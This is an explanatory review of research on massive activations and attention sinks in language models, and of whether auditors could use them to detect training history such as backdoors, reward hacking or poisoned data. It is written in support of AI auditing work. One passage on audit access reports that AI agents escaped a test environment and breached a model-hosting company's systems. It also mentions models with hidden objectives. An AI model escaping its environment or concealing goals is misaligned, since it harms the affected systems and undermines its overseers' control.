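# Do extreme activations reveal how a language model was trained?

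## What extreme activations are and what a record of training would be

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every stage of its computation, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Most are small, but a few are enormous and appear in the same places for almost any text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta that uses 4,096 numbers per token. In that model, only numbers 1415 and 2533 in the list take extreme values, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. The largest value is around 2,600, while the median is about 0.2.

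Across 100 different texts, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four extreme values to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four ordinary values did no harm, and neither did replacing the extreme values with their averages over many texts. So the model depends on the extreme values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

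Extreme activations that barely depend on the input must come from the weights, and the weights come from training. This raises the question of whether an auditor could use these activations to learn something about how developers trained the model, perhaps something the developers did not disclose or did not know.

### Hidden states, attention and gradients

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is its hidden state, and one coordinate of that list is a channel (many papers say "dimension"). In the transformer design behind LLaMA and most of its successors, each block adds its output to what is already there:

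new hidden state = old hidden state + F(RMSNorm(old hidden state))

Each block F is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a large value written early stays until a later block cancels it. In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme activations appear in layer 2 and last until layer 30 of 32.

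RMSNorm rescales the hidden state to a fixed length before each block processes it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write it as the hidden state divided by its length and multiplied by the square root of the number of channels, leaving aside a learned scale for each channel. With 4,096 channels, no value can exceed 64 in magnitude before that scale is applied. If a hidden state has two entries near 2,560 and −1,510 and all others are below 1 in magnitude, RMSNorm shrinks the two large entries to about 55 and −33 and the rest to under 0.03, so little of the token's other content remains.

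An attention block contains several heads. In each head, every token assigns weights to itself and the tokens before it, and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. A function called softmax makes each token's weights add up to one, so they can't all be zero even when none of those tokens has useful information.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The gradient measures, for each value, how a small change would alter the loss. Training computes gradients backwards through the layers, so hidden states have gradients as well as weights do. "Training pressure" here means the tokens, channels or weights where those gradients are largest.

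### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Three kinds of extreme value recur in this literature, and papers have used the word "outlier" for more than one of them. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) includes a table that translates between different papers' terms.

An outlier dimension is a channel that is unusual over many inputs. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) follows earlier work in requiring a variance at least five times the average over all channels. The early explanation was that these channels reflect word frequency, with common tokens having much larger values in them than rare ones.

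A massive activation is a single number at one token and one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues require its magnitude to exceed 100 and to be at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied a strict version of this test to 24 recent open models, taking the median within the single token, and 20 passed. The definition matters, since Qwen2.5-1.5B failed despite a peak of 7,968. The other values at that token are also large, so the ratio is only about 574. The thresholds also work poorly for small models, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, dropped them and tracked whichever channel was largest at the sink token.

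An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever it says, usually the first. The common measure is the sink ratio. For a text of T tokens, let A(t,k) be the weight that token t gives to token k in one head. The average attention that token k receives is

α(k) = (1/T) × [A(1,k) + A(2,k) + … + A(T,k)]

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a head as a sink head if α(k) exceeds 0.3 for some token in the first half of the text. The sink ratio is the share of heads across all layers that are sink heads, averaged over texts of 64 tokens. For scale, if every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token of such a text would receive about 0.07 of each token's attention on average.

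The 0.3 threshold is a convention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure for the first token in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and fairly insensitive to text length, and wrote that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare a token's total attention with the average total in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, and mention a cut-off of 1,000 times the average. No token in a 64-token text could reach that cut-off, because the average total is 1 and the maximum is 64. Sink figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

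Massive activations and attention sinks usually fall on the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated them by changing the normalisation in a 7-billion-parameter model. In one variant, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 92 while the sink ratio fell only from 46% to 42%. The relation between massive activations and channels that are large everywhere is less settled. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten channels with large values at many tokens, and none of them was 1415 or 2533, the channels with massive activations. In the much larger Qwen3-235B, however, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that channel 1423 is both massive at the first token and raised at most others.

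Researchers can even disagree about whether a model has massive activations. Qiu and colleagues reported none in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose attention has a built-in learnable sink. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, over 7,000 times the median at that token. Qiu and colleagues plotted averages over all layers, whereas Chen, Tian and colleagues took the maximum, which may explain some of the gap.

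### Three readings of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that extreme values mark where training pressure was concentrated. This can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Read most literally, extreme activations record which tokens received large gradients. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue for a version of this in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients flow back and add up there, making it what they call a gradient sink. They typically measured gradients there 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens, and they interpret massive activations as a learned response that reduces this "localized training pressure". Even if they are right, the record would be much the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one, because the first token collects gradients in nearly every model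 of this kind. For models that others had trained, they computed the gradients afterwards on fresh text, so they did not observe the gradients from the original training run.

On a broader reading, extreme activations record the data and settings of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text. Such a record could at least differ between models. McClendon and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights during training, and found that the peak size of the massive activation was approximately proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

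The most important possibility for safety is that extreme activations may record a particular learned behaviour. This could be a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, or reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. It could also just be the subject of the last fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower set of examples that turns a base model into a finished one. Extreme activations can record any of these only if learning the behaviour changes them in a way that other training does not.

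"Extreme" can also refer to three different quantities. The first is the size of a value, where McClendon and colleagues distinguish the value itself, its ratio to the median and the overall size of the token's hidden state, because the ratio can rise while the value falls. The second is the activation difference, which is the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's on the same text. The third is direction, the weighted combination of channels along which activations point. Adding 0.1 to each of 4,096 channels moves a hidden state a distance of 6.4 along one direction, but the change is negligible in a channel already at 2,557. Detecting a backdoor from a direction therefore doesn't show that massive activations reveal backdoors.

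### Four checks

Any claim that an extreme value reveals training history has to survive four questions.

1. Does the extreme change when only the history changes? Comparing unrelated models cannot settle this. Chen, Tian and colleagues found a peak of 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, but the two differ in architecture as well as training. The cleaner test compares models with the same architecture and one deliberate difference in training. Researchers often build model organisms for this purpose, models that they train to have a known flaw.

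2. Does it point to one history and not several? A high peak could reflect low weight decay, or simply longer training: in four checkpoints of Ling-mini, the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. The location of the extreme is no safer. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed, and the three largest channels at the sink token were entirely different in each.

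3. Does it differ from what harmless training produces? Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 97% in the base version of Mistral-7B and 88% in the chat version, a fall of nine points after ordinary instruction tuning. An auditor who saw a fall of that size in a suspect model could not treat it as a warning. The comparison has to be with benign fine-tuning of similar length and kind, not only with the untouched base model.

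4. Can an auditor measure it with the access they have? A signal that exists only in a laboratory's own training logs may be real and still be of no use to an outsider.

### Who audits, and with what access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of output words. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean having the logs and system prompts of a deployed model but none of its internals. For extreme activations, it is clearer to list what the auditor has than to use these labels.

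| What the auditor holds | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Behaviour only, none of the extremes |
| Activations through a controlled interface | Massive activations and outlier dimensions; the sink ratio if attention weights are included |
| The weights | All of these on any text, plus gradients computed after the fact |
| The weights and the base model | Activation differences as well |
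| The weights, training checkpoints, data and settings | How the extremes developed, next to the documented history |

The last row usually describes the developer, who has the least need for an indirect record because they already have records of much of the training history. But a developer may not know that someone secretly added poisoned examples to the data.

Outsiders typically get what is listed in the first row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited", and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access remains limited even after serious incidents. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external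 investigation. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

More access can help. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to prompts did not. Because the successful team also had the data, the result does not show that internals alone would have been enough. The main exception to the general shortage of access is open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama 4, which *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives as cases where users can run their own evaluations. Anyone with the hardware can measure extreme activations in these models directly. If the developer has also released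 the base model, they can measure the activation differences too.

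## Why the first token has massive activations in Llama and Qwen models

An auditor who finds an activation near 2,557 in an open model has to know what produced it before treating it as evidence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most detailed explanation for Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models in *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026). They followed the values block by block through seven released models, then trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model to find out which design choices matter.

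### How a feed-forward block produces the values

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations come from the feed-forward block of layer 2. Blocks in the middle of the network add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels, so the values barely change until layer 31, where the feed-forward block outputs values of similar size and opposite sign, bringing the sum back to the normal range. In Qwen3 8B, the massive activations appear in layer 7 of 36, and blocks in the last two layers cancel them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the feed-forward blocks in layers 4 and 5 of 28 build them up.

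The feed-forward block can do this because it multiplies two functions of its input together. For a normalised hidden state h with d channels, it computes

F(h) = W_down · [ SiLU(W_gate · h) × (W_up · h) ]

where × multiplies entry by entry. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn h into a longer list of numbers, and W_down turns the product back into d channels. SiLU is a smooth switch that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.

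For the first token in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU's output is close to its input, so they dropped it from the formula. Each output channel k is then a weighted sum of products of two linear functions of h, which makes it a quadratic form:

F(h)_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

Here S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. Such a matrix splits into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a multiplier called an eigenvalue. For most channels no eigenvalue stands out. For the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so its eigenvector s, a direction of length one, determines almost the whole output:

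F(h)_k ≈ λ (s · h)²

RMSNorm has already given h a length of √d. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s · h = √d cos θ, and therefore

F(h)_k ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation gives λ√d cos θ, but the √d cos θ term should be squared. With 4,096 channels, a hidden state pointing in a random direction has a cos²θ of 1/4,096 on average, so the block outputs about λ. A hidden state pointing exactly along s produces an output 4,096 times as large. The block therefore amplifies one direction, and most tokens have almost no component along it.

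The extreme channels of a model share nearly the same eigenvector, so when a token's vector points in that direction, they grow in magnitude together, in proportion to their eigenvalues. On this account, the values of 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B reflect two eigenvalues in a ratio of about 1.7 to −1.

Someone with the weights could find the extreme channels without running the model on any text. The matrices behind the quadratic forms are exceptionally large only for these channels, and only in the blocks that write or cancel the massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, the channels with exceptionally large matrices are 788, 1384 and 4062, the same channels in which massive activations appear.

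### Why the first token points in that direction

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is exactly one in every head. Its attention output is therefore its own normalised hidden state multiplied by a matrix that is the same in every prompt. A later token's attention output also depends on the tokens before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix moves the first token towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

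When every item in a model's vocabulary was tested in first position, 31,887 of 32,000 items (99.65%) produced massive activations in Llama 2 7B, as did 149,587 of 152,064 (98.40%) in Qwen2.5 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3 8B. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Apart from a few exceptions, mostly rare characters, whether a token produces massive activations therefore depends on its position rather than its identity.

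A fixed map still leaves open why so many different tokens end up near one direction. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, point to the effect of averaging. Suppose the vectors that attention mixes all have length one and share a common component of size α. If a token gives them weights p₀, p₁ and so on, the expected squared length of the mixture is

α² + (1 − α²) × (p₀² + p₁² + …)

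The first token's squared weights sum to 1, so the mixture keeps its full length. If a token spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, the sum is 0.25. With α = 0.5, the expected squared length then falls to 0.44 because the differing parts partly cancel.

Measurements in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. The output of the first attention block has a length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. The gap between the first two tokens is only 6%, but Peng and colleagues also found that the first token's output keeps a steadier direction from one text to another, which the next feed-forward blocks can detect. They cite an intervention by other researchers that supports the general idea. Those researchers turned a token in the middle of a text into an attention sink either by preventing it from attending to earlier tokens or by artificially raising the variance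 of its attention output. Scaling up the token's hidden state did not have this effect.

Llama prompts normally begin with a special start-of-text token, which could have caused the attention sink at the first position. When Peng and colleagues removed this token from Llama-3.1-8B's prompts, the first position's sink ratio fell from 94% to 89% across all layers, but stayed at 95% from the third layer onwards. The model therefore rebuilt the sink from position alone. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, however, the ratio fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the start token, so Mistral relies on the start token's embedding. An auditor who measured both models in normal use would see similar sink ratios despite their different causes, but removing the start token would nearly eliminate the sink in Mistral and leave it mostly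 intact in Llama.

Full stops and newlines can have massive activations too, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to the model processing them much like the first token. The embeddings of these tokens align with RMSNorm's learned scales, so they are unusually large after normalisation. In several early attention heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. This makes it nearly as isolated as the first token, which can attend only to itself, so the same amplifier produces massive activations.

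### From massive activations to attention sinks

After RMSNorm, little remains of a token with massive activations except its extreme channels. Those channels keep fixed proportions, so the normalized vectors of all such tokens are nearly identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, these tokens' vectors point in varied directions before layer 2's feed-forward block. Afterwards, the cosine similarity between them approaches 1, which means they point in almost the same direction.

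An attention head distributes its attention by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each candidate token. It computes the key by multiplying the candidate's normalised hidden state by a matrix. If only two or three channels of that hidden state matter, the key is a combination of two or three rows of the matrix and is almost the same in every text. In heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so most of the attention goes to the token with the fixed key.

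If this geometry is right, each head needs enough dimensions to keep the fixed key apart from the other keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by varying the number of dimensions per head while holding the total across heads constant. The sink ratio was 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 46% with 32 heads of 128, and 52% with 16 heads of 256.

In a trained Llama model, the sink depends on the extreme channels. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped three of them in Llama-3-8B and the sink disappeared. The older models GPT-2 and Pythia, which use a different normalisation called LayerNorm, produce their sinks by other means. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position, and the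 structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these parts still form sinks. Producing sinks through massive activations is therefore specific to one family of designs, although that family includes most of the open models that an outsider is likely to audit.

### One layer or one channel

Two other papers from 2026 give more compact explanations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activations to one layer per model and give the normalisation step a larger role. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's values lie mostly in channels with large learned RMSNorm scales, so the feed-forward block receives a vector with a much larger norm for the first token than for the others. When they removed the RMSNorm step before that block, the massive activation remained but was considerably smaller. When they removed the feed-forward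 block itself, raised values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The second result does not fit the title well, since other layers evidently supply part of the effect.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to one channel in the input of one feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is channel 894 in layer 2. In one example, this channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at later tokens. Every other channel stayed below 2 at the first token. When the researchers fed the block random numbers, moving the largest into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

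Their mathematics also corrects a weak step in the earlier derivation. They measured how similar SiLU's input and output are for the first token, and the cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. Dropping SiLU from the formula is thus reasonable for the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed in most detail, and poor for some others. Mao and colleagues instead let one input channel take a large value x. Each entry of W_gate · h then grows in proportion to x, and SiLU passes the positive entries and suppresses the negative ones. The entries of W_up · h also grow in proportion to x, so the product grows with x²:

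F(h) ≈ x² × (a fixed weighted sum of columns of W_down)

In Llama-3.2-1B, a single column has 99.98% of the squared weight in that sum, and its large entries are in the channels where massive activations appear. The square of 8.8 is about 77, so a coefficient of around 5 is enough to reach the model's peak of roughly 400. In the five other models examined, two or three columns with similar shapes fill this role together.

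The accounts agree that an early feed-forward block responds quadratically to a feature of the first token and that the residual stream preserves the result. The eigenvector account would also predict a gating channel if s lay almost entirely along one channel. But the evidence for a single channel is weaker than it first appears. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured the share of attention the token received in the next layer. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 and the massive activations vanished. At any value above −2.5, including zero, the share stayed near 0.89. Later tokens with values near zero in that channel have no massive activations, so something else about the first token's input must help set it apart.

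The papers also disagree somewhat about the layer where the massive activations begin. Shi and colleagues found that they begin at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which agrees with Sun, Canziani and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B they report layer 6, and for its instruction-tuned version layer 7. But Mao and colleagues found them in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Peng and colleagues found that the first token takes on its large, fixed form within two layers in Llama-3.1-8B itself. The earlier onset has more support for the Llama models. As Mao and colleagues acknowledge, these findings don't explain why training settled on channel 894 rather than another.

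### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same dataset, changing one part at a time, to test whether the extremes would appear under other designs. Tracing a mechanism in finished models can't show this. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the steps and batch size in their appendix multiply to 10 billion. The table shows the largest activation, the sink ratio and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

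| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (RMSNorm before each block) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Conditional gate per channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Conditional gate per head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
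| Fixed gate per channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| Plain two-layer feed-forward block (GeLU) | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, before the result joins the residual stream. This prevents a single block from writing a value in the thousands, and the peak falls to 520. The query-key variant applies the input normalisation only to the queries and keys, which lowers the peak further. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a massive activation no longer has the benefit of shrinking the other channels, and the peak drops to 153. All three models still have sinks, and the DynamicTanh model has more than the standard one. They produce sinks in a different way, which is compatible with Li's result that a finished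 Llama model loses its sink along with its extreme channels.

The quadratic amplifier in the feed-forward blocks explains why extreme activations appear suddenly and why they are so large in current models, but some arise without it. A model with no feed-forward blocks still reached 637, with its extreme activations growing gradually over many layers.

Conditional gates reduce both attention sinks and massive activations. A conditional gate multiplies the attention output by numbers that the model computes from the current hidden state, so the model can turn a head down when the head has nothing useful to add. Without a gate, a head can get a similar effect by placing its attention on a sink token that contributes very little. With conditional gates per channel or per head, the sink ratio fell to about 5% and the peak activation to about 200. A gate with fixed values hardly changed the sink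 ratio, which suggests that a gate replaces the sink only if its values depend on the text.

The position of the gate also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small pilot study, cites an earlier ablation that placed a gate after the value projection, the step that computes what each token passes on. This gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token's share of attention remained at 0.297.

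Sun, Canziani and colleagues report one result per design and don't show how much it varies across random seeds, so small differences, such as 46.0% against 44.7%, may be noise. The largest drops in peak value are so big that noise is unlikely to explain them.

### Whether models need the extremes

Because the perplexities were nearly equal, Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks a by-product of design that isn't functionally necessary. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers serve a necessary function. RMSNorm shrinks the other channels when one is very large, so a model can adjust the strength of a token's content by changing a single number. For example, if a token has 4,096 channels with values of about 1, raising one channel to 640 shrinks the rest to about 0.1.

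The learned scales support this reading. In one of their models, channel 304 is large at nearly every token, and its learned RMSNorm scale falls as low as 0.004, while most other scales stay near 1. The large value changes the vector's length, and the scale then removes nearly all of that value before it reaches the next block.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to train 2-billion-parameter models without large activations. In the standard model, activations peaked at 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. When they capped activations at 100, training broke down early. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked often and ended slightly higher, at 1.970. With DynamicTanh, activations peaked at only 73, but the final loss was 2.216, making perplexity almost 30% higher than the standard model's.

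That last result conflicts with the table above, where DynamicTanh did not hurt performance. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of the difference. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, plain DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, while their standard model trained at 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline, which may have been too low for a DynamicTanh model to become unstable. If so, massive activations help a model tolerate higher learning rates, and a comparison at a low rate would not show the benefit. No one has tested this explanation by running both designs across the same range of rates at both sizes.

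The two groups agree more about gates. Qiu and colleagues found that gated attention lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 2,800 and the loss to 1.957. Adding a small gate after each RMSNorm step lowered them further, to 430 and 1.951. With gates in place, even capping activations at 10 did little harm. In a larger, 24-billion-parameter model, the extra gate raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. These results support the view that the model needs some way to rescale, and that a gate can do this better than a large activation. They don't explain why training needs the rescaling.

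Removing the extreme activations after training can harm a model, because its other weights have adapted to them. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest values at the first token in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 87% to 29%. But masking a tenth of the channels, chosen by their learned RMSNorm scales, weakened the attention sink and slightly improved most scores.

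### What an auditor can infer from a peak value

In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, changing only the normalisation, with the same training data, changed the peak by a factor of 25 with DynamicTanh and 41 with the query-key variant. Differences that large could hide any effect of training history, so an auditor should compare peaks only between models with the same normalisation, feed-forward design and gating. For open-weight models, the published configuration and code show whether these match.

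A lack of extremes is equally uninformative. Qiu and colleagues measured a peak activation of only 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention. That is below even the lower threshold of 100 for a massive activation. Channel 1572 was still consistently larger than the others across tokens, so the model has an outlier dimension without a massive activation. The usual link between attention sinks and massive activations is also weaker in hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with linear attention, a form that needs less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens in these models rank lower and less consistently by activation size, and that the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer. Searching for the largest activation would therefore be a less reliable way to find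 sinks in them.

If every prompt begins with the same start token, that token's massive activations can't show whether a backdoor trigger appears later in the prompt. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on the weights and the token itself. Its massive activations could still differ between a clean model and a backdoored one. Later tokens' activations, and how much those tokens attend to the first one, can change with the prompt.

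## Whether massive activations answer gradients that gather on the first token

The forward mechanism explains how an early feed-forward block produces a value in the thousands, but not why training would favour such a large value. Once a few channels dominate, RMSNorm means that making them ten times larger barely changes what later blocks receive. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao argue that the size matters when training passes gradients back through the network. They argue that gradients from later tokens gather on the token that attention favours, and that a very large hidden state there reduces them.

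### How attention carries gradients backwards

In an attention head, each token s has a value vector v(s), which holds what the token passes on to others. The head's output for token t is a weighted sum of these vectors:

y(t) = A(t,1) v(1) + A(t,2) v(2) + … + A(t,t) v(t)

Here A(t,s) is the weight that token t gives to token s. Let g(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to y(t). Since v(s) enters each later output multiplied by A(t,s), the chain rule gives

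gradient at v(s) = A(s,s) g(s) + A(s+1,s) g(s+1) + … + A(T,s) g(T)

Exactly the same attention weights carry values forwards and gradients backwards, so a token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them.

Suppose a text has 2,048 tokens, and each token puts half its attention on the first token and half on itself. The attention weights on the first token add up to about 1,024, and those on any other token add up to 0.5. If every g(t) were the same vector, the first token's value gradient would be about 2,000 times as long as any other token's.

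The measured excess is much smaller. Chen, Lin and Yao compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens, in models they trained themselves and in four released models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B). The median ratio over layers was typically between 10 and 100.

Their first theorem helps explain the gap. It treats each g(t) as a shared average μ plus noise. The noise has an expected squared length of at most σ², and the expected inner product of the noise at two different positions is at most ρ in magnitude. Let M be the sum of the weights pointing at token s, and S the sum of their squares. Then

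M²|μ|² ≤ expected squared length of the gradient at v(s) ≤ M²|μ|² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

The shared part of the gradients adds up in proportion to M. Unrelated noise partly cancels, so its total length grows only with the square root of S. In the example, S is about 512 for the first token and 0.25 for every other token. If the gradients had no shared part and their noise were uncorrelated and had the same strength σ everywhere, the two lengths would be about 22.6σ and 0.5σ, a ratio of 45. The same attention pattern can produce a ratio of 45 or of 2,048, depending on how much the later tokens' gradients have in common. The measurements suggest that they have only a little in common.

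Several other things lower the measured ratio. It combines all the heads in a layer, though not every head has a sink, and it combines the gradients that arrive through queries, keys and values. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect. The excess comes through the keys and especially the values, where the spike was several times larger. Finally, the 31 comparison tokens are near the start of the text, so more later tokens can attend to them than to an average token.

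### How a large hidden state damps the gradient

Let rms(x) be the root mean square of a hidden state x, which RMSNorm divides by, and γ its learned scales. The second theorem bounds the gradient that passes back through this step:

|gradient at x| ≤ (largest |γ| ÷ rms(x)) × |gradient at the output|

The bound is lower for a longer x because RMSNorm keeps only the direction of x, and a change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. In LLaMA2-7B, the two extreme values of about 2,557 and −1,507 alone give the first token an rms of 46, so its bound is 46 times lower than that of a token with an rms of 1. That factor is the same order of magnitude as the gradient excess measured in other models, although nobody has matched the two numbers within one model.

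The residual stream also carries a gradient past each block unchanged, which adds to the damped gradient from the block. Chen, Lin and Yao followed gradients through individual attention blocks. At first tokens with massive activations, the gradient grew enormously inside the block, and RMSNorm then shrank it more than at any other token. In most layers, the total gradient had about the same norm after passing back through the block as before. Feed-forward blocks amplified the gradient much less at the first token, which suggests that attention causes the excess.

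An independent test supports the damping law. In a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to one large channel at a time, then measured the gradient at the sink token. If damping depends on the hidden state's overall size, the gradient's length multiplied by the rms should stay constant. The product was 0.94 after they removed the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 after they removed other large ones. So the damping depends on the whole hidden state and not specifically on the most extreme value. However, the test covered a narrow range, because removing the largest channel changed the rms by only about 5%, whereas two channels account for nearly all of the rms in LLaMA2-7B.

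The theorems show that a large hidden state would damp the gradient, but not that training will produce one. Training lowers the loss, and a smaller gradient doesn't by itself do that. Training could still plausibly produce a large hidden state. Because RMSNorm discards the length of x, the gradient it passes back is almost perpendicular to x, and a step perpendicular to a vector always makes the vector longer. The hidden state of a token with a larger gradient would then grow faster until its own size damped the growth. But training adjusts weights, not hidden states directly, so this argument is only suggestive, and the causal claim needs an experiment.

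### Reducing the gradient while keeping the sink

If massive activations are a response to the excess gradient, a model with another way to reduce that gradient should have smaller ones. Chen, Lin and Yao built such a model with a modification called V-scale, which shortens each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

new v = v × |v|² ÷ (|v|² + C)

C starts near the typical squared length of a value vector at the beginning of training, and each head then learns its own adjustment to it. V-scale affects sink tokens most because they tend to have unusually short value vectors. If |v|² is a hundredth of C, about 1% of the gradient perpendicular to v passes back, and about 3% of the gradient along v. If |v|² is a hundred times C, almost all of the gradient passes back. V-scale does not directly change attention weights, which depend on queries and keys.

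They trained models of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens of web text, and compared each V-scale model with a standard one that had the same data, optimiser and configuration. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. At both 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, the attention sinks remained and were slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's hidden state and the output of the feed-forward blocks at that token both became clearly smaller. V-scale doesn't rescale feed-forward outputs, so the smaller outputs must reflect what the blocks had learned.

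A test at low numerical precision confirmed that the extremes had shrunk. When a model stores its activations as 8-bit numbers with one fixed range for all tokens, a single huge value stretches the range and leaves little precision for the rest. With activations stored this way, the standard 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding one of several facts in a long text fell from 65% to 3%, while the V-scale model's fell from 72% to 56%. At normal precision, the two models predicted text equally well, each with a perplexity of 22.8.

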